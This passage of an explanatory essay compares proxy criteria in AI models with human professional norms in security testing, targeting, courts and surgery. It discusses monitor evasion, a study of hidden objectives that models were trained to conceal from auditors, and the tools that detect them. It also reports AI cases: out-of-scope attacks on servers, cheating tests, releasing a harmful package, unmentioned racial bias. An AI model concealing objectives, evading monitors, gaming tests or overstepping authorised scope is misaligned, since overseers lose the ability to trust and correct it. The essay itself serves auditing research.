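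What an auditor finds also depends on which text they can read. By a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their working notes and about 28.6% of their final answers. Young concludes that the models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. A simpler possibility is that answers are summaries and leave many things out. In either case, an auditor who sees only the answers will miss most of the acknowledgements.

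These percentages depend partly on the classification method. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. A hint is also an unusually visible influence, because it is a separate piece of text that the model can refer to. The hiring bias had no such text, and no explanation mentioned it. A high rate of acknowledging hints is therefore weak evidence that a model would disclose a criterion it had learned in training.

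A model's mention of a property doesn't prove that the model used it. In tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast cited demographic details as an advantage in university admissions but called them irrelevant in loan decisions. Training a model to reason didn't make it more open about its criteria on the loan task, where QwQ-32B and a sibling model without that training had the same number of unmentioned biases.

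Some researchers think that tests with hints make written reasoning look worse than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't reflect everything the model computes. Karvonen and Marks suggest that the value of written reasoning depends on the task. A model may need to write out the steps of a difficult problem, and those steps then affect its answer, but it can judge a résumé without them and still produce a plausible justification.

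If a criterion appears in the model's reasoning, an auditor can treat it as a lead and test it with minimal pairs or an intervention. The auditor still has to test for other criteria when only acceptable ones appear in the reasoning.

Models' reasoning may also be becoming a weaker source of evidence. In September 2026, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quoted the documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model through its reasoning. OpenAI says the findings that Astra could evade its monitors come largely from tests that instructed it to do so, and the company found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text. But a learned proxy can be missing from a model's reasoning even when the model isn't trying to evade monitors. The hiring models' reasoning omitted race without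 an instruction to hide it.

### Audits for hidden objectives

To measure how well auditors perform, researchers can plant an objective in a model and ask them to find it without telling them what it is. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit the flaws of reward models. They had also trained the model to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. They contrast this with an exercise by Taylor and colleagues, in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough for auditors to find models that deliberately underperformed.

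Four teams are too few to compare methods, and people can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. AuditBench therefore uses an AI agent to audit 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

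The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. At the end, it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times. The success rates across all models included these:

| Tool given to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model continue a raw text | 58.0% |
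| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied prompts with the first words of the model's answer supplied | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated behavioural test | 30.9% |
| Activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to write the prompts. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it on the models that had received the stronger training against confession.

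Finding relevant evidence inside a model is easier than interpreting it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed the tests without solving them. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to programming competitions, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Features were more useful with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Auditing exposed the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with features about regulation and government. But supplying the first words of answers to many varied prompts worked in 15 of 16 runs and required no access to activations.

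These results show that a method's success in a demonstration, where researchers know what they are looking for, may not predict how useful it is in an audit. Reading activations may still be useful, because the auditor was a fairly small model and a better one might interpret the features correctly.

### From planted objectives to unplanned criteria

In AuditBench, the auditor's success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded with 51.3% of the models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing it, but with only 22.2% of those that had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing. The best tool, which had the model continue a raw text, reached 86.6% in the easier group. In the harder group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage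 points.

A learned proxy is more like a behaviour learned from demonstrations than one learned from documents. The pipe model's training data contained no document describing its reliance on trees, so a prompt that makes a model reproduce such documents would not reveal that reliance. The high success rates for models trained on documents therefore probably don't carry over to unplanned criteria.

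Sheshadri and colleagues give another reason for caution. They planted the behaviours with brief additional training on a narrow subject, which changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. A criterion that develops over the whole of training may be more diffuse and so harder to find. On the other hand, an unplanned criterion may be easier to find because nobody usually trains a model to conceal it. The 22.2% rate is therefore neither a lower nor an upper limit for unplanned proxies.

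The auditor in AuditBench also knew that there was something to find, and had ten guesses. An auditor of an ordinary model does not know whether the model has an unwanted criterion, and would have to investigate all ten guesses even if none was right. But the scoring can underrate an auditor, because the models had quirks before the researchers planted any, and an auditor that correctly identified one of those earlier quirks would still fail.

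Researchers looking inside models have found real unplanned proxies, including the blue borders around the aeroplanes. But these discoveries do not show what share of proxies the method finds, because nobody knows how many others the same models contained. A fairer test would use models with biases that behavioural tests have already established, such as the hiring models, and give them to auditors who have not seen the results.

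## How human professionals differ

People who do delegated work also use convenient criteria. A security tester may recognise a client's computers by their names, and a gun crew may recognise a rocket launcher by its outline. These criteria can fail just as a model's can, so professions have rules about what members must do before acting on one. Security testing and military targeting have some of the most explicit rules. Studies of judges and surgeons show how people behave when a convenient criterion conflicts with the purpose of their work.

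### Written permission in security testing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* recommends a written plan for every test, however small. The plan lists the systems that testers may examine, for example by network address, and the ones they must leave alone, such as a payroll database that the organisation cannot risk losing. If some of the organisation's systems are on another company's network, that company usually has to consent in writing too.

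Some tests also have *rules of engagement*, which NIST (2008) describes as detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties establish before a test starts. These rules authorise actions that an organisation's policies normally forbid, such as breaking into a computer.

Suppose a plan lists 40 addresses, and a tester finds a file server with the client's name but an unlisted address. The name is good evidence that the server belongs to the client, but it doesn't give the tester permission to attack it. Under NIST's guidance, the tester should ask the contact person named in the plan. That person might discover that the client sold a division last year and that the server now belongs to the buyer. In the incidents of 2026, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 treated a matching name as enough.

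The list of addresses is itself a specified proxy for the systems whose owners have agreed to the test, and it can be wrong. For example, a hosting company may have given one of the 40 addresses to a different customer since the client signed the plan. A tester who followed the list would then attack that customer's system with written permission only from the client. The list therefore works best alongside the other rules, which require the consent of outside owners and a contact the tester can ask when the evidence and the list disagree.

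Testers may depart from the plan only with specific permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed it or the person in command. If a test causes an incident, NIST recommends that testers stop until the organisation has dealt with it and approved a restart, though in many cases they need to stop work only on the affected systems. NIST also recommends that they reread the plan during the test, especially before they try to exploit weaknesses. Rereading may help models too, since a reminder about scope stopped Anthropic's model far less often when the reminder was a few turns old.

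Security testers must check their findings because automated tools report many vulnerabilities that don't exist. A second tool often repeats the first one's mistakes, and asking a second subagent to verify the first one's work has the same weakness if both use the same criterion. NIST considers manual examination more accurate, though it can take much longer.

The rules also make individuals answerable. NIST recommends that testers record the time, tool and commands for every test, preferably with a program that captures each keystroke. Each tester should have an account that nobody else uses. If the payroll system fails, the client can then find out what each tester was doing at the time. The records can also clear a tester of a false accusation. An outside firm may have to pay for damage it causes, which gives it a reason to ask before attacking a server it is unsure about.

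These are recommendations, so they don't show how often testers follow them. But they make a violation easy to recognise, because anyone can compare the log with the signed list.

### The duty to verify a military target

The law of armed conflict has no equivalent of the owner's consent, so it relies more heavily on verification. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides this duty into four parts. Consider a drone operator who sees a long vehicle with tubes on its back and thinks it is a rocket launcher:

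- **Information gathering.** The operator, or someone else on the staff, collects evidence about the vehicle and its surroundings.
- **Reliability assessment.** They consider how far to trust that evidence. The picture may be old or unclear, or the enemy may have built a decoy.
- **Legal characterisation.** They decide whether the facts make the vehicle a military objective that the law allows them to attack.
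- **Individuation.** They confirm that the vehicle they are about to hit is the one the evidence describes, and not a lorry that has since parked in the same place.

Sari stresses that the duty concerns the particular object. Attackers may know that rocket launchers are military objectives, but they must still determine whether this vehicle is a rocket launcher or a lorry carrying pipes. In terms of Moyes's diagram, they must check that each object inside the target profile is also inside the circle of intended targets.

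A target approved in advance still has to be checked against the latest information. The British military manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters, which may stop being a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere. The Norwegian manual requires soldiers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him.

The duty is to make the effort, not to be right every time. At the conference that drafted the rule, governments rejected an absolute duty as unrealistic, and they still disagree about how much doubt should prevent an attack. In a commentary, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for more information even if doubt is slight. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Sari thinks no fixed threshold can be right, because the necessary certainty depends on the military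 advantage and the harm a mistake would do.

Courts can examine an attacker's reasons afterwards. When an international tribunal tried the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar for the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the judges looked for credible intelligence to support the choice of target and found none. They did not accept a bare claim that enemy forces might have been there. According to the British manual, responsibility extends from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative.

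Following the procedure doesn't guarantee that a target is lawful. Sari cites the military scholar Merel Ekelhof, who points out that a formal "positive identification" can rest on one intelligence source that doesn't establish the target's legal status. An officer can then complete the form correctly without verifying that the target is lawful, in which case the completed form has become a proxy for verification.

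### Verification by a machine

Sari also asks how this duty could apply to weapons that choose their own targets. He compares two designs based on Israeli weapons. The Harpy circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, compares the signal with a library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives onto the source if they match. Operators decide in advance which radars are lawful targets. The weapon identifies its target by the emission that defines the category, so there is little room for a proxy.

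The other design is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that can learn what a type of target looks like. In standard use, the operator assigns each bomb a target. Sari imagines a version that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and artillery, ranks what it finds, and attacks. This weapon would recognise vehicles by *learned proxy features*, and its reliability would depend on how closely those features matched the legally relevant ones. A lorry carrying pipes might have enough of the learned features to be recognised as a target.

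The ICRC argues that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful, and concludes that whoever activates a weapon that selects its own targets must assess every strike it might make, over the whole area and period of its use. Sari objects that this is impossible, because the duty concerns a particular object and the weapon has not yet found one when it is activated. If only people could make the assessment, every such weapon would be unlawful, which is not the ICRC's position. He therefore thinks the law allows a machine to verify a target if it can do so well enough. But if a person could feasibly do it with more confidence, the duty to do everything feasible would require that person's involvement, other things being equal.

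His argument shows that approving a category of targets cannot replace checking the individual target, but not that a learned component can do the checking. A court could examine the intelligence behind the shelling of Dubrovnik, but the features that made a weapon mistake a lorry for a launcher may be much harder to find, as Moyes had warned.

### Passing the buck in bail hearings

Rules like these describe what professionals should do. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Dhami, 2003) examined what some of them actually did, by comparing how well two models predicted bail decisions in two London courts. One was a complex model that followed the principles of due process by weighing the relevant information about a case, and the other was a simple rule. The simple rule predicted the decisions better in both courts.

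The rule was based on what others had already decided. If the prosecution opposed bail, for example, the rule predicted that the magistrates would decide against it too. Otherwise it used another earlier decision, such as that of the police or a previous bench. Dhami calls this "passing the buck". Relying on earlier decisions might have been sensible if they had reflected the facts of each case, but they were not significantly related to those facts. The magistrates were therefore using a proxy for risk that had little connection with the evidence in front of them.

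A rule can predict a decision without being the way someone reached it. Let *p*, *b* and *o* each be 1 if the prosecution, the previous bench or the police favoured restrictions, and 0 otherwise. The simple rule then predicts restrictions whenever

p + b + o ≥ 1

A rule that stops at the first unfavourable opinion out of three can also be written as a weighted sum with equal weights and a low threshold. Someone who weighed the three opinions could therefore make exactly the same decisions as someone who followed the rule. Whether the rule outperforms a weighing model depends partly on how the researchers choose the weights.

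In *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, Leiser and Schatzberg (2008) compared models of judges' decisions using 639 case files from traffic courts. They let each kind of model select its best number of variables, tried several ways of ordering or weighting the variables, and tested the models on cases not used to build them. They did not reproduce Dhami's finding that the simple rule was superior. Their judges were professionals deciding on sentences rather than bail, so both results may be correct. Together, the results suggest that professionals sometimes decide by a very simple rule, but not that they generally do.

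Less is known about soldiers. Banks and Dhami (2014), in *Normative and descriptive models of military decisions to deploy precision strike capabilities*, found a "surprising dearth" of research on how people make these decisions. They expected people to use shortcuts, based on general research on human decisions, which is weaker evidence than a study of actual strikes.

### What judges see in a face

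A person can also use a criterion without knowing it. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. The law requires the judge to base this decision on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a model to predict judges' decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. They had 51,751 usable arrest records from 2017 to 2020, including police photographs of the defendants.

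A model given only the photographs accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in the decisions. The researchers divided defendants into four equal groups by the model's estimate of how likely they were to be jailed. The actual jailing rates of the highest and lowest groups differed by 20.4 percentage points. The rates for people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes differed by only 4.8 points.

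Race was not the main explanation, because the photographs predicted the judges' decisions almost as well after the researchers controlled for age, sex, race, skin colour and facial features that psychologists had already linked to people's reactions, such as attractiveness. People who tried to guess the decisions from the photographs did only modestly better than chance, so the model was using something that they had mostly missed.

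Ludwig and Mullainathan used artificial photographs to find out which facial features the model relied on. They altered each face to make the model's predicted chance of detention as high or as low as possible while changing little else. The pairs resembled the minimal pairs that auditors use, except that the model's predictions determined what to change. The researchers showed the pairs to paid volunteers, who learned to pick the face with the higher predicted chance of detention almost 70% of the time. The volunteers then described the difference in their own words.

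Many of the volunteers named how well groomed the person looked. When the researchers held grooming constant in a second set of pairs, the volunteers named how wide or full the face was. Both features also predicted the judges' decisions. The overall detention rate was about 23%. The rate for the best-groomed quarter of defendants was 5.5 percentage points lower than for the worst-groomed quarter, and the difference for full faces was 7 points. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either pattern.

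These are correlations, and the judges had information that the model lacked, such as the police account of the arrest and the lawyers' arguments. Grooming might be correlated with something that judges properly consider. The researchers found that neither feature seemed to be merely a sign of drug use, mental illness or poverty. They also ran an experiment in which lay volunteers played the judge and saw criminal records with randomly altered photographs. The volunteers were more likely to jail defendants who looked unkempt or thin-faced, but this doesn't establish that judges react the same way. If they do, they are using a learned proxy in much the same sense as a model that identifies lead pipes by trees.

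### Surgeons under report cards

Holding professionals accountable can itself create a proxy. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart bypass patients for individual hospitals and surgeons. The states wanted to help patients find good surgeons and give surgeons a reason to improve. They adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who has examined a patient usually knows more about the risk than the records show. Surgeons could therefore improve their figures by refusing patients who were sicker than their records suggested.

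An invented example shows how this can make the published figures better and the results worse. A hospital has 200 patients and can operate on only 100. Of the 100 who are very ill, 30% will die without the operation and 10% with it. Of the 100 who are healthier, 2% will die without the operation and 1% with it. The official records do not show who is in which group.

| | Operate on the very ill | Operate on the healthier |
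|---|---|---|
| Deaths after surgery | 10 | 1 |
| Deaths without surgery | 2 | 30 |
| Published death rate | 10% | 1% |
| All deaths | 12 | 31 |

Someone who looked only at patients who had surgery would conclude that the hospital had become ten times safer. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, therefore also studied elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so surgeons could hardly choose who arrived at the hospital with one. The researchers used national records from 1987 to 1994 and calculated

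effect = (change in New York and Pennsylvania) − (change in other states)

After the report cards appeared, surgery in the two states shifted from sicker patients to healthier ones. The number of operations rose, costs went up, and health outcomes got worse, particularly among sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues also cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and 59% of the cardiologists who referred patients to them said it had become harder to find a surgeon for the severely ill.

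The report cards also had benefits. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* notes that more of the sicker heart patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for them. Several earlier studies had found large improvements in New York, but they looked only at patients who had surgery, the group that selection distorts. Dranove and colleagues measured short-run effects, and their method assumes that nothing else changed differently in the two states. They thought surgeons might also have improved their work in ways that would benefit patients later.

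The death rate was a specified proxy, but nobody told the surgeons to avoid patients who were sicker than their records suggested. They understood the purpose of surgery better than any model, and many still changed whom they treated because the published figure affected their reputation.

### The reports about Lavender

Human review can also become too brief to serve its purpose. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a machine-learning system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. He relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the system marked as many as 37,000 people and that the army knew about 10% of its choices were errors. Officers reportedly often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

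The army denied this account, saying it did not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definitions.

If the officers' account is accurate, the check could have caught very few errors. Suppose the system marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 10 of those 100 are women. Confirming that each target is male removes the 10 women and leaves 90 errors among 990 people, so the error rate falls only from 10% to about 9%. The US military's law of war manual, which Sari cites, explicitly states that being a male of military age is not, by itself, a sufficient basis for attack.

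In Sari's terms, the officers would have left most of the information gathering and the reliability assessment to the system, and confirming a target's sex would have added almost nothing to the legal characterisation. A human would still have approved every strike. The army and the anonymous officers disagree about whether the approver really examined the evidence, and a signature alone is not proof either way.

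### Whether people are easier to examine

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can be easier to examine than people. When an employer rejects a woman, a court has to infer the reason, and the employer may hide it or not know it. With an algorithm, investigators can look at the training data and the objective, change one input and run the decision again. Their argument depends on laws that make organisations keep these records and let investigators see them.

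Ludwig and Mullainathan's study of how defendants' faces affect judges' decisions supports part of this. They couldn't rerun a hearing with the same defendant better groomed, so they had to build a model of the judges and experiment on that. The experiments showed for certain only what changed the model's output, whereas investigators who can test an algorithm directly are testing the system that makes the decisions.

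One reply is that investigators often lack the access they need to rerun a decision, and journalists in Rotterdam lacked it for two years. Another is that rerunning a decision helps only when someone already suspects which criterion the system is using, and a language model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

Human professionals can also be questioned before they act, an advantage the argument underrates. If a colleague asks a tester why an unlisted server is in scope, the tester has to find a reason the client would accept, and the question may prevent the attack. But this works only for criteria people are aware of. A judge who doesn't know that grooming affects his decisions can't report it, just as the hiring models' explanations never mentioned race.

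The argument is therefore strongest when an organisation has preserved the model and given outsiders access to it, and when those outsiders can vary the suspected criterion. It doesn't show that algorithms are easier to examine in general.

### Differences in kind and differences in degree

A tree-based pipe model has no information about what lead does to people or why the city wants to find it. It therefore cannot detect when its criterion stops serving that purpose, which makes it different in kind from a plumber. A language model is a less clear case, because it may recognise the limits of its task when asked and still ignore them, as Opus 4.7 did. Surgeons who turned away very ill patients also knew what surgery was for. The difference between a language model and a person may be mainly how reliably they use their knowledge of the purpose when making a decision.

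**Sanctions.** A tester can lose a client, and a soldier can go to prison. Nobody can punish a model in this way, although its developer can retrain or withdraw it. This is a difference in kind, so the people who build and use the system must answer for it. In a June 2026 draft that Sari discusses, a United Nations group on autonomous weapons states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Sanctions are not a complete remedy, because they push people towards whatever their superiors measure, as the report cards did.

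**Variation between individuals.** Human judges differ in their habits, but an organisation can run the same model in every office. If two reviewers each wrongly approve 10% of bad cases and their mistakes are independent, both will approve the same bad case only 1% of the time. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and sees the same file, the figure stays close to 10%. Similarly, an applicant whom the model rejects at one office is unlikely to succeed at another.

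People share habits too, so this difference is one of degree. The model of the Mecklenburg judges learned from their decisions as a group, so a preference that only one judge had would probably have been too weak to detect. Appearance seems to have influenced judges commonly enough to predict decisions across the county. But copies of a model share every learned preference, including odd ones that would cancel out among people.

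**Speed.** People also decide quickly when they have many cases. Pretrial hearings in many parts of the United States last only a few minutes, and the London magistrates generally decided quickly. Models can do in a second what takes a magistrate several minutes, so an error can affect many more cases before anyone notices. Speed also makes it harder to justify stopping to ask. Sari accepts that involving a person in targeting may sometimes slow an attack until it no longer has military value. In a welfare office, though, a decision can usually wait until the next morning, and asking mainly takes staff time.

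A human reviewer may catch a learned proxy if they know the purpose, have time and see independent evidence. If they have 20 seconds and see only the model's own output, they are likely to repeat its error, whatever professional rules apply.

### Professional norms written for models

AI developers have begun to write such norms for their models. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position. The standards include staying within what others have asked and authorised it to do. When the model meets an obstacle during a long task and can't see a way to finish, it should say so rather than get around a safeguard. Anthropic also warns it to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a boundary doesn't apply.

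OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, includes a rule that agents working with little supervision should act within an agreed "scope of autonomy". This scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must pause for clarification or approval. It resembles NIST's written plan, but a user who types a one-line request has rarely settled all of these points.

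Writing a norm down doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Mythos 5 released its harmful package months after Anthropic published the warning about situations that seem unreal. The case shows that a model can state a norm and then find reasons not to follow it, though it doesn't show how much the constitution had influenced the model's training.

The evidence is better for specific instructions given at the right moment, such as the user's note that stopped Opus 4.7 in every rerun. An unclear scope seems harder to handle, because the model has to notice the gap before it can ask about it. NIST's guidance for human testers requires the client to settle the scope before work begins, so a tester's own judgement about what looks like the client's property matters less.

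Whether a model refuses also depends on its role, as the experiments with delegated requests showed. A model that follows a norm in conversation may therefore not follow it as a subagent that receives only an instruction from another agent. The closest human equivalent would be a junior tester who receives a list of addresses without the signed plan. NIST recommends that everyone on the team, not just the leader, read and understand the plan.

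Stopping and asking also require a way to pause the work and a person who can answer. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the command for abandoning the task didn't work. NIST's plan for human testers names a main contact and a substitute. An agent that works overnight needs at least a way to suspend the doubtful part of its task until someone can answer.
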